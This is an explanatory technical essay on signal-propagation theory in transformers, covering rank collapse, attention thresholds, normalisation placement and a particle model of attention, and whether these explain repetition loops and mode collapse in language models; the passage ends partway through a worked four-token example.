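# Can signal-propagation theory explain repetition loops and mode collapse in language models?

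## Three kinds of collapse and what the theory describes

Signal-propagation theory is a mathematical account of how the vectors inside a deep neural network change in size, and how similar they become to one another, as they pass from layer to layer. It usually assumes that the layers are infinitely wide and that the network is at initialisation, when its weights are still random because training hasn't begun. For transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, the theory predicts rank collapse, in which the vectors for all the words of a text end up pointing in the same direction, given enough layers.

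Language models also fail in two ways that users can see. A model can fall into a repetition loop, writing the same phrase over and over. And after the training that turns it into an assistant, a model may give much the same answer each time it gets the same request, which researchers call mode collapse. All of these failures involve things becoming alike, so they might share a cause. Whether signal-propagation theory can identify one depends on what becomes alike in each case, and where.

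### How a transformer produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and it represents each token by a vector of 2,880 numbers (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The model looks up a starting vector for each of the five tokens. Every token then keeps one running vector from the first layer to the last, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) writes out one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose layout many later models share, as two additions:

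a = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x′ = a + MLP(Norm(a))

Here x stands for the vectors of all tokens as they enter the layer and x′ for the same vectors as they leave it. Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. This step is necessary because each layer adds more vectors to the residual stream, and the stream's length grows with depth, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains. Norm rescales only the copy that goes into the attention or MLP step, so the stream itself keeps its full length.

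The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Tokens exchange information only through attention. The model multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function exponentiates a token's scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The token then receives the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. In models that generate text, a token can use only its own value and those of earlier tokens. Averages over the same collection of values tend to resemble each other more than the values themselves do.

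After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the final token, "the", into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns these scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.4 for "mat" and 0.2 for "sofa". That completes one forward pass. A sampling program then draws a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

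The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program divides all scores by T before the softmax. If two tokens' scores differ by one, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. As T goes to zero, the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

All of this describes a model whose weights are already good. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how one openly published family of models was trained. Pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, teaches the model to predict the next token. Midtraining follows on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents completes the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference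 optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse, and reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where a program can check the result. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 processors. Signal-propagation theory, in its usual form, describes the network just before any of this training begins.

### What becomes alike, and how to measure it

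| Failure | What becomes alike | Where to look | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank collapse | Vectors of different tokens | One forward pass | Mean cosine similarity between token vectors |
| Repetition loop | Successive stretches of text | One output | Share of repeated word sequences, or loop rate |
| Mode collapse | Whole answers | Separate outputs for one prompt | Mean semantic distance between answers |

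Under complete rank collapse, the vectors for the five words in "The cat sat on the" all point in the same direction at some deep layer, so later layers can't distinguish "cat" from "sat". The name comes from linear algebra, where a table of numbers has rank one if its rows are all multiples of one row. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, average it over all pairs of tokens in a sequence and track the average through the layers, which can be done before the model generates any text.

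A repetition loop appears only when the model generates text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a competition problem about pairing the letters A to L into six two-letter words. Under greedy decoding, the model counted the pairings correctly, derived the same minor fact several times, and then repeated one statement, "the word is the pair sorted", without ever stopping. Early models such as GPT-2 were known to loop. Looping became rarer as chat models improved, but it has returned in models that reason at length.

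*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) measures repetition through n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The score is one minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams. If each word counts as a token, "the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" contains eight two-word runs, only three of them distinct, so it scores 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. Pipis and colleagues study long chains of reasoning and count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. By this rule, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses to competition problems, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, its larger teacher model. Looping fell as the temperature rose. Both measures count exact repeats, so they would largely miss the stage at which the model rederived the same fact in slightly different words.

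Mode collapse shows up only across multiple outputs. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the answers clustered around "time is a river". *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) quotes one model's "Time is a river, relentless and silent" and another's "Time is like a river, always flowing in one direction". Each sentence is good on its own and contains no loop. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) similarly describes outputs that look original to the person reading them but are repetitive as a large collection.

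To measure this, researchers use a separate embedding model to turn each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning, then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to a prompt. One minus that average is the mean semantic distance. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* for 23 models on 390 prompts in 13 languages. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, answers from two different models 0.750, and answers from two different people 0.657. Each of these vectors represents a finished text, whereas rank collapse concerns the cosine similarity of vectors for single tokens inside the model. High similarity of one kind is not by itself evidence of the other.

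Semantic similarity is also easy to misread. Jiang and colleagues found that a model's answers to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. But two answers to the same prompt share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas also exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original data do so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the paper reporting this comparison, also includes a result that is harder to dispute. It classifies 750 time metaphors from 15 models by content, without using embeddings, and finds a river in 80.5% of them.

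Counting distinct n-grams over a pool of answers penalises larger pools, which matters when comparing 50 model samples with three human answers, so Davey and colleagues compare answers in pairs. They also found that the smallest models looked diverse in some languages because their output was gibberish.

### Two inputs in a random network

The theory began with networks much simpler than transformers. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri et al., 2016) studied fully connected networks, which have no attention or tokens, and in which every unit of a layer receives a signal from every unit of the layer before. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights, adds a random number (a bias) to each unit, and applies a nonlinear function φ such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The theory describes whether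 two different inputs, such as two photographs, become more or less alike as they pass through many layers of the same random network.

As long as the two are close together, the answer is a single multiplication, which Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, states in its plainest form. If D is the squared distance between the two signals at one layer, then at the next layer

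D′ = χ₁ · D

and after l layers the distance has changed by the factor χ₁ multiplied by itself l times. With χ₁ = 0.9, fifty layers shrink D to about half a per cent of its starting value. With χ₁ = 1.1 they would enlarge it more than a hundredfold, although the growth levels off once the signals are far apart. Networks with χ₁ below one are in the ordered phase, where all inputs merge. Those with χ₁ above one are in the chaotic phase, where even near-identical inputs separate. The boundary, χ₁ = 1, is the edge of chaos.

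What sets χ₁ is mostly the spread of the random weights. Poole and colleagues draw each weight with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in a layer, and each bias with variance σ_b². Dividing by N stops the sum of N incoming signals from growing with the width. Two quantities then suffice to follow the pair. One is q, the mean square of the signals arriving at a layer's units. The other is c, the correlation between the two inputs' signals, which plays the role of cosine similarity. They obey

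q′ = σ_w² · ⟨φ(√q · z)²⟩ + σ_b²

c′ = (σ_w² · ⟨φ(u₁) · φ(u₂)⟩ + σ_b²) / Q

The angle brackets mean an average over random variables. Here z follows the standard bell curve, and u₁ and u₂ follow bell curves with variance Q and correlation c. The value of q typically settles at Q within about four layers, while the correlation takes about twenty layers to settle. Poole and colleagues simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, and the results closely matched both equations.

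Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always solves the second equation. The slope of the equation at c = 1 determines whether nearby inputs converge to that solution. This slope is χ₁ = σ_w² · ⟨φ′(√Q · z)²⟩, where φ′ is the derivative of φ. Larger weights raise χ₁ and push the network from order towards chaos.

The merging is easiest to understand when φ does nothing and each layer is linear. Each layer then multiplies both the mean square q and the covariance of the two inputs by σ_w² and adds σ_b². Both inputs receive the same bias, so it cancels in their difference, and the mean squared difference is multiplied by σ_w² at each layer. When σ_w² is below one, this difference shrinks while the bias keeps adding to the part the inputs share. When σ_w² is above one, a linear network's signals grow without limit. Tanh bounds them, which allows a stable chaotic phase in which the correlation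 settles below one.

Even at the edge of chaos, the gap 1 − c still shrinks with depth. Caesar's expansion includes a small second-order term there, which makes the gap shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of layers. This is far slower than the exponential merging in the ordered phase.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) made the theory of untrained networks useful in practice by predicting how deep a network can be and still train. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a characteristic number of layers, ξ = −1/ln χ₁. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two standard sets of small images and found that training worked as long as the depth stayed below about 6ξ, which is about 57 layers for χ₁ = 0.9. They observed the factor of six but could not derive it. They also showed that χ₁ governs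 the gradients, the correction signals that training sends backwards through the layers, which vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The theory earned its reputation by predicting whether a network can start to learn, but it did not predict what the network would do afterwards.

### What infinite width buys

The recursions don't depend on the individual random weights because the network is infinitely wide. Each unit sums N random contributions, and for large N this sum follows a bell curve whatever the details of the contributions. Averages over the N units of a layer also equal their expected values. Every random network with the same σ_w² and σ_b² therefore has the same effect on a given pair of inputs, so two equations can describe that effect without tracking millions of random weights.

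Real layers have a finite width N, so their averages fluctuate by a relative amount of about 1/√N, and these fluctuations multiply from layer to layer. Caesar illustrates the effect with a distance that each layer multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. The average distance over many networks stays constant, but in a typical network the distance shrinks by one per cent every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A typical finite network is therefore slightly further into the ordered phase than the infinite-width equations indicate. To compensate, σ_w² has to rise by about 8/N in tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05.

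The effect of finite width depends on depth relative to width. In Caesar's example of a network 64 units wide, the median squared gradient falls to 8% of its original value over 96 layers, at a setting where the infinite-width theory predicts no change. That network is deeper than it is wide, whereas gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers, a depth-to-width ratio of 1 to 80. Transformers are not tanh networks, so the figures won't carry over exactly, but of the theory's two idealisations, infinite width looks less serious than random weights.

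### From two inputs to loops and samples

A fully connected network processes each input separately, while a transformer combines information from different tokens in every attention layer. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) extends the correlation calculation to transformers and stresses that it follows tokens of the same sequence, where earlier work followed separate data points. The merging of two inputs then becomes the merging of token vectors, which is rank collapse.

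Signal-propagation theory, by itself, describes only how similar the vectors at different token positions are in one forward pass of an untrained model. To explain repetition loops, one must also show that trained models keep enough of this similarity and that it leads to repeated text. Similarity could lead to repetition because the model computes each next-token prediction from the vector at the latest position. If successive positions carry nearly the same vector, greedy decoding will pick the same token again and again, producing "the the the". This doesn't explain loops over a whole phrase, which require a different prediction at each position within the phrase and therefore vectors that remain distinct.

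The theory is even further from describing mode collapse. Every sample for a given prompt starts from the same vectors, because the same tokens pass through the same weights. Samples differ because tokens are drawn at random, and how much they can differ depends on how spread out the next-token probabilities are. The recursions above don't connect that spread to the similarity of the prompt's tokens. It remains to ask whether an argument can link the theory to repetition loops and mode collapse, and whether it would hold for the trained models in which they occur.

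## How attention with random weights makes tokens alike

Attention makes tokens more alike because it gives each token a weighted average of the same values, and these averages lie closer together than the values themselves. If two tokens have values 0 and 10, and each puts a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other, their values become 4 and 6. Each layer with these weights shrinks the gap to a fifth of its previous size, so a second layer gives 4.8 and 5.2, and a third gives 4.96 and 5.04.

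With random weights, attention usually averages tokens almost evenly. The query and key weights start out small and random, so the dot products of queries and keys are close to zero, and softmax turns these nearly equal scores into nearly equal attention weights. If the attention weights were exactly equal, every token would receive the same average, and one layer would make all tokens identical. Real transformers avoid this partly because each layer adds the average to the token's old vector instead of replacing it. This addition, the "x +" in the GPT-2 formula, is the skip connection.

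### Attention on its own

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, worked out what happens without skip connections or MLPs. Let r be the distance between the token vectors and the nearest arrangement in which all tokens share one vector. They proved that a single attention layer changes r to at most

r′ ≤ C · r³

where C depends on the size of the weight matrices. After L layers the starting distance appears with the exponent 3 × 3 × … × 3, or 3^L, which is why they call the collapse doubly exponential. With C = 1 and a starting distance of 0.5, three layers bring the bound down to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than a hundred-millionth.

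Averaging with fixed weights, as in the example with 0 and 10, shrinks the distance by a constant factor at each step. Attention shrinks it faster because its weights depend on the tokens. Softmax's output does not change when a constant is added to every score in a row, so only the differences between tokens can make one token's weights differ from another's. Those differences enter the calculation three times, through the query and key that produce the scores and through the values being averaged. As the tokens become more alike, so do their attention weights, and the next averaging step shrinks the distance by a larger factor.

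The theorem applies to any weights below a certain size, random or not. It guarantees collapse only for tokens that already lie fairly close together, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse well beyond that range. They fed 128-token extracts from Wikipedia biographies to BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once and fills in missing words, and to its relatives ALBERT and XLNet. When they removed the skip connections, the tokens collapsed rapidly in all three models, both before and after training.

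BERT lets every token attend to every other, whereas text-generating models use a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to such masks. Attention alone still collapses exponentially as long as there is one token that all others can reach, directly or through intermediate tokens over several layers. Under a causal mask, this is the first token. Restricting attention to a short window of neighbours slows the collapse, because the first token's influence then needs many layers to reach the end of the text.

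Dong and colleagues trained a single transformer layer to move two points along two halves of a circle, then ran it repeatedly on its own predictions. Without a skip connection or MLP, the two points drifted together and stopped following the circle. The drift was slower in wider layers and hardly visible at a width of 128. The experiment shows collapse with depth, because running one layer repeatedly on its own output is the same as running a deep network with identical layers. Its resemblance to a repetition loop in generated text is limited, because a language model draws a definite token at each step and starts the next forward pass from that token's stored vector.

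### What skip connections and MLPs change

Skip connections let information go through or around attention at each layer, so it can take many routes through the network. In a 12-layer network with one attention head per layer, one route avoids attention altogether, 12 pass through it once and 66 pass through it twice. Routes through many attention layers deliver nearly the same vector to every token, while routes through few preserve the differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues tested this on small trained transformers by keeping only routes that passed through a given number of attention layers. Routes through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8 on a memorisation task and above 0.6 on sorting letters, but long routes did little better than guessing.

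The paper's formal result on skip connections proves only that infinitely many settings of the weights avoid collapse. The example given sets all value weights to zero, so attention does nothing. The result doesn't establish whether typical random weights avoid collapse.

MLPs can push two similar vectors apart. In the bound above, adding MLPs multiplies C by the largest factor by which an MLP can stretch the distance between two inputs, so the bound allows slower collapse with a more powerful MLP. When the researchers removed the skip connections from BERT, keeping the MLPs made little difference. They caution that removing the connections gave the MLPs inputs unlike any in their training.

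Noci and colleagues calculated that, with random weights, ordinary skip connections only delay the collapse. They simplify the calculation by assuming perfectly even attention. Let q be the average squared length of a token's vector and p the average dot product between two different tokens, so that their similarity is p/q. In a long sequence, even attention adds the same vector to every token. If a factor α multiplies the attention output before the addition, each layer increases both q and p by α²p. Since q − p stays fixed while p keeps growing, p/q approaches one.

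With α = 1, p doubles at every layer. If q starts at 1 and p at 0.1, the similarity reaches 0.47 after three layers and 0.99 after ten. Making α smaller in deeper networks limits this increase. If α is 1/√L in a network of L layers, p grows by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.72 over the whole depth, and from the same starting values the similarity ends near 0.23 however many layers there are. The calculation treats the MLPs as linear, so they multiply p and q by the same factor and don't change the similarity.

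High similarity between tokens hinders training because it shrinks the gradients of the queries and keys. If all tokens have the same value vector, every weighted average of them is that vector, so changing the queries or keys doesn't change the output, and their gradients are zero. Noci and colleagues proved this for complete collapse and estimated the effect for partial similarity. In their estimate, the squared gradient of the queries is proportional to (1 − similarity)², so at a similarity of 0.9 it is one per cent of its value for unrelated tokens. The gradient of the value weights instead grows with similarity.

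Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all weights, so it handles such a mismatch badly. Adam, the standard alternative, adapts the step size to each weight. On German-to-English translation, plain gradient descent scored 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and Adam scored 35.4. With scaled residual branches, no normalisation layers and a factor inside the softmax to enlarge the query and key gradients, plain gradient descent reached 35.7, which showed that the theory had identified a real obstacle to training.

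### Even attention, sharp attention and the threshold between them

The assumption that attention is perfectly even is inaccurate when a network's random scores are large. Giorlandino and Goldt dropped it and used the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. The model describes a system with an enormous number of possible states. Each state has an energy drawn at random from a bell curve, and its probability is an exponential of that energy divided by the sum of the exponentials for all states. One row of an attention matrix at initialisation has the same form, with tokens in place of states and random scores in place of energies.

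The comparison also indicates how large the scores must be for attention to behave in interesting ways. In Derrida's model, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of particles N, and the standard deviation of the energies is proportional to √N. An attention row over T tokens has T states, so log T takes the place of N. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore write the standard deviation of the scores, for token vectors of standard length, as β√(log T), where the single number β controls how sharp attention is.

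The softmax divides by a sum of T exponentials, and two groups of tokens compete to dominate it. The highest score among T random draws lies about √(2 log T) standard deviations above the mean, and its exponential can be huge. But far more tokens have moderately high scores. When β is small, the many outweigh the few, and attention spreads over a large number of tokens. When β is large, a handful of top scores makes up most of the sum. For infinitely long sequences the change is abrupt and happens at

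β_c = √(2 / (q(q − p)))

For unrelated tokens with q = 1 and p = 0, the threshold is √2 ≈ 1.41. It rises as tokens become more alike, because similar keys receive similar scores and softmax cancels the part that all the scores share.

To turn this into an update for similarity, Giorlandino and Goldt use the sum of the squared weights in a row, Y. If a token spreads its attention evenly over T tokens, Y is 1/T, and if it attends to one token only, Y is 1. In the limit of infinite width and infinite sequence length, Y is 0 below the threshold and 1 − β_c/β above it. An attention layer changes the similarity ρ = p/q to

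ρ′ = ρ / ((1 − ρ) · Y + ρ)

The numerator comes from the dot product between the outputs of two different tokens, and the denominator comes from the squared length of a single output. Averaging over many tokens cancels what is particular to each and leaves only what they share, so the numerator and denominator are equal when Y is 0. Sharper attention keeps some of what is particular to each token.

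If q = 1 and the similarity is 0.5, then β_c = √(2/0.5) = 2. At β = 1, attention is below this threshold, so Y = 0 and the similarity becomes 1 after one layer. At β = 4, Y = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and the new similarity is 0.5/(0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

Even sharp attention has therefore made the tokens more alike. Resetting the length to 1 after each layer and applying the formula again with β = 4 raises the similarity to 0.84 and then 0.98. By then the threshold has risen to about 9.3, well above β, so the next layer completes the collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt describe the sharp phase as preserving diversity, which is fair for a single layer, but a stack of attention layers without skip connections would still collapse from this starting point.

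The sharp phase has its own failure, called entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a token spreads its attention. Above the threshold, each token attends to only a few others, and the random weights alone determine which ones, regardless of what the text means. In one-layer transformers that Giorlandino and Goldt trained to fill in missing words, large initial query and key weights soon drove the entropy close to zero, and the models failed to learn effectively. A smaller learning rate helped somewhat. Skip connections can't solve the problem because they carry information around attention without changing which tokens it selects.

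Giorlandino and Goldt show that below the threshold, the query and key gradients vanish for long sequences even if the tokens are still different, so the result of Noci and colleagues is a special case. This vanishing depends on all pairs of tokens being equally similar. Skip connections pass a usable gradient to the embeddings, the stored starting vectors of the tokens, on the first training step. The resulting update makes the similarities unequal, and attention can begin to learn. Small query and key weights combined with strong skip connections are therefore the workable starting point.

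Real sequences are too short to show a sharp threshold, because the results depend on the logarithm of sequence length. The calculation starts to lose accuracy at about half of β_c, and simulations with 1,024 tokens showed a gradual transition.

### A map of which networks can train

Giorlandino and Goldt then add the other components of a complete transformer layer one at a time. A skip connection of strength α_SA adds α_SA² · q to the squared length and α_SA² · p to the dot product. The MLP follows correlation equations like those of Poole and colleagues, and normalisation resets q to 1. Suppose attention is even, the similarity is 0.5 and the variance factor for the value weights is 0.2, as in their experiments. After the attention step, the similarity is (0.1 + 0.5)/(0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.55 with a skip connection of strength 1, and (0.1 + 2)/(0.1 + 4) ≈ 0.51 with one of strength 2. This small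 difference accumulates over dozens of layers.

Repeating the update for many values of β and α_SA maps where a 60-layer BERT-type network can train. Entropy collapse occurs when β is above √2, the threshold in the first layer. Below that threshold, rank collapse occurs if α_SA is too small to preserve differences between tokens through all 60 layers. The network can train in the remaining region, where β is small and α_SA is large. The minimum α_SA depends on depth, so a setting that works for 12 layers can fail for 60.

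Giorlandino and Goldt tested the map by training models to fill in 15% of the words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

| Predicted outcome | Layers | β | α_SA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 60 | about 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | Learned |
| Rank collapse | 60 | about 0.02 | 1 | Failed |
| Entropy collapse | 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | Failed |

They used only 12 layers for the last group so that rank collapse couldn't be the reason for the failures. β ≈ 0.02 is the default in a widely used software library, and a skip strength of 1 is standard, so the 60-layer model that failed was an ordinary BERT design. Strengthening the skip connection was enough to fix it. This is good evidence that the theory identifies the right cause, but a handful of runs can't show how accurately it predicts the boundaries.

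MLPs can also keep tokens from becoming alike. With tanh in the MLPs and weights large enough for the chaotic phase, the similarity between tokens in an untrained network settled below one and stayed there for 200 layers. But gradients explode in this phase, as they do in the fully connected networks where it first appeared.

The equations fit text-generating models less well. Under a causal mask, early tokens attend to only a few others, so pairs of tokens are not equally similar. In an untrained 50-layer causal model given about 200 tokens, the theory closely matched the last 50 tokens but not the first 50. Collapse in such a model therefore affects the later tokens of a long text.

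### Whether LayerNorm can prevent collapse

LayerNorm is a common version of the Norm step, and its role has been disputed since the first proof. Dong and colleagues argued that it has no effect, because an attention layer's value weights can absorb the rescaling of its output. Wu and colleagues found an error in the algebra. A weight matrix acts on all tokens in the same way, so it can't reproduce LayerNorm's rescaling, which uses a separate factor for each token.

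LayerNorm can't separate two tokens that already point the same way, because scaling a vector doesn't change its direction, but it can change how much each token counts in the next average. Wu and colleagues show this with two tokens in two dimensions. The first token attends only to itself, and the second attends equally to both. The value matrix turns any vector (a, b) into (a, b + wa), with w = 2, for example.

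When the layer is applied repeatedly, the first token settles at (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on where it starts. Suppose it settles at (0, 1) and the second token is at (−0.5, −0.87). Their average is (−0.25, 0.07). The value matrix turns this into (−0.25, −0.43), which has the second token's original direction but half its length. LayerNorm restores the length, so the second token returns to where it was, and the value matrix has exactly cancelled the first token's pull. Without LayerNorm, the second token's own contribution would halve at every layer until only the first token's pull remained.

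The general theorem is that suitable value matrices allow stable arrangements, or equilibria, of any rank from one up to the maximum. The proof establishes stability only in the sense that these arrangements reproduce themselves and a sizeable set of inputs avoids complete collapse. In simulations, the arrangements attracted nearby inputs only from certain directions and over small regions. The same paper proves that with orthogonal value matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, tokens collapse exponentially despite LayerNorm, given mild conditions on the input.

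So whether a network with LayerNorm avoids collapse depends on its value weights. Random weights are not chosen to prevent collapse, but Wu and colleagues found that adding LayerNorm to an untrained attention-only network kept the distance between tokens well above zero, even at 128 layers. But they measured total distance rather than angle, so the distance could stay constant even if the tokens' cosine similarity were close to one.

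### Longer contexts

Rank collapse usually means that token representations become more similar with depth. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) showed that they also become more similar within a single attention layer as the text gets longer.

Their explanation uses the eigenvalues of the attention matrix, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular patterns across the tokens. The weights in each row add up to one, so a pattern that is the same for all tokens passes through unchanged and has eigenvalue 1. With random weights, all other eigenvalues shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of tokens, so a text four times as long halves them. As the text gets longer, the gap between the first eigenvalue and the rest widens, and what the tokens have in common increasingly outweighs their differences.

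Nait Saada and colleagues measure the result with the stable rank, which roughly counts the directions that carry a substantial share of the signal. They prove that it approaches one as the text gets longer. Untrained encoders of the BERT family showed the effect on ordinary sentences, even though the proof assumes that token vectors start at right angles to each other and real ones don't. Skip connections and LayerNorm didn't prevent the effect in the team's simulations. But the team draws the value weights with a much larger variance than usual, which probably leaves the skip connection too weak to matter.

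Giorlandino and Goldt's threshold also helps explain this. If the size of the scores stays fixed while the text gets longer, β falls as 1/√(log T), and attention moves deeper into the even phase. The fall is slow, with β dropping by 29% as the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million.

The problem comes from a single eigenvalue, so subtracting 1/T from every attention weight is a simple remedy. This removes the plain average of all the values from each token's update. In the theory of Nait Saada and colleagues, the stable rank then grows in proportion to T. Rank still collapses with depth, though more slowly, because repeated multiplication by random value matrices reduces rank even in an untrained network with no mixing between tokens. With the same subtraction, Giorlandino and Goldt's 30-layer model learned in a setting where the standard version failed.

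### Where the normalisation goes

The original transformer normalised after each addition, as Norm(x + Attention(x)), a layout called post-norm. GPT-2 uses pre-norm, x + Attention(Norm(x)). Practitioners switched to pre-norm because deep post-norm networks are hard to train, and work from 2026 explains the difference by the relative size of what each layer adds.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, study causal models, the kind that generate text. At initialisation, each token's attention output is close to the plain average of all tokens up to that point. Adding this average to the residual stream makes tokens more alike, by an amount that depends on the average's size relative to the stream. Post-norm resets the stream to the same length at every layer, so this relative size stays constant. In a pre-norm network the stream keeps growing, so the contribution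 of layer l shrinks roughly as 1/l. If the first layer contributes one unit, 48 post-norm layers contribute 48 units in total, and 48 pre-norm layers about 4.5.

For a long text with the standard initial weights, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a rise in similarity of about 0.026 per attention step when the tokens are halfway to collapse. The MLPs reduce similarity, but by at most about 0.011. To check the cause of the rise, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average over preceding tokens from attention, much as in *Mind the Gap*, and similarity stopped growing at initialisation.

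They also studied post-norm networks during training, which most of the theory doesn't cover. Once the tokens are nearly identical, training updates lengthen the vectors just before each normalisation step. During backpropagation, normalisation divides the gradients by that greater length, so the earlier layers, where the tokens could still separate, receive almost no gradient. In 48-layer models trained on C4, a large collection of web text, the vectors grew and the gradients shrank as predicted.

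*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks without attention. It measures how many independent changes to the input still affect the output. This number falls steadily with depth under post-norm and levels off under pre-norm, again because of the size of each layer's contribution relative to the skip connection. Its value at initialisation predicted which networks would learn to classify a standard set of small images. The same protection can make a network gain less from its depth, because if most of the signal goes around the layers, the network acts like a collection of shallow networks. Many leading models leave the layers' contributions at full strength instead of shrinking them by the 1/√L rule.

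Some recent designs replace LayerNorm with a function like tanh, applied to each number separately, which also keeps values within bounds. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculates the effect on gradients. In a pre-norm network, the mean square of the stream, q, grows in proportion to depth. Each MLP step multiplies the gradient by one plus a term proportional to 1/q with LayerNorm, or to 1/√q with tanh. Over b layers, the gradient therefore grows like a power of b with LayerNorm and like the exponential of √b with tanh, which is eventually much faster. In image-classifying transformers, the tanh-like versions were indeed more sensitive to depth and initial weights, and a gentler slope in the function made them easier to train.

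### What a collapsed network can learn

The experiments behind these results measure loss, classification accuracy or translation quality. They confirm that a network's state at initialisation affects whether it will train. They don't measure whether a successfully trained model repeats itself, or how much its answers vary.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a prediction about text. If every position carries the same vector, the model must give the same next-token probabilities at every position, whatever the text so far. The best it can do is match how often each token occurs in the training data. In their collapsed runs, the loss stayed close to what this strategy would produce.

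Greedy decoding from a fully collapsed network would output the most common token forever, and sampling at a temperature of 1 would output common words at random. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the letter pairings correctly before it began to repeat itself, which a fully collapsed network could not have done.

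## Attention as a system of interacting particles

An average similarity of 0.5 can mean that all the tokens in a text have drifted halfway together, or that they have split into two tight groups at right angles. Distinguishing these cases requires tracking individual tokens. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) does this with a mean-field model that treats tokens as particles moving on the surface of a sphere, with depth as time.

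The sphere represents normalisation, which gives all vectors the same length, so they differ only in direction. Time can replace the layer number because the skip connection makes each layer shift a token from its current position, and many small shifts resemble continuous motion.

### The equation and an example with four tokens

The velocity of token i is

ẋᵢ = Pᵢ [ (1/Zᵢ) · Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) · xⱼ ]

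Here xᵢ is the position of token i, a vector of length 1 with d coordinates. The dot product ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ equals the cosine similarity of two tokens, because both have length 1. The number β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. It multiplies the similarities directly, whereas Giorlandino and Goldt's β comes with a factor of √(log T). Dividing by Zᵢ, the sum of the exponentials over all n tokens, makes the attention weights add up to one. Pᵢ removes the part of the pull that points along xᵢ, which keeps the token on the sphere.

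Unlike a real layer, this one has a single attention head, no MLP, and identity matrices for its query, key and value matrices. The attention score between two tokens is therefore their similarity, so every token scores highest with itself.

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle and an angle describes each token. Take four tokens at 0, 40, 140 and 180 degrees, with β = 4. The first token has similarity 1 with itself, 0.77 with its neighbour, and −0.77 and −1 with the other two. Multiplying by 4 and exponentiating gives 54.6, 21.4, 0.05 and 0.02. The first token therefore puts 72% of its attention on itself, 28% on its neighbour and less than 0.1% on the far pair. On a circle, the pull of another token is its weight times the sine of the angle between the two, here 0.28 × 0.64 ≈ 0.18 radians, or about 10 degrees per unit of time. Moving all four tokens in steps of half a unit gives these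 angles:

| Time | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 40° | 140° | 180° |
| 0.5 | 5° | 35° | 145° | 175° |
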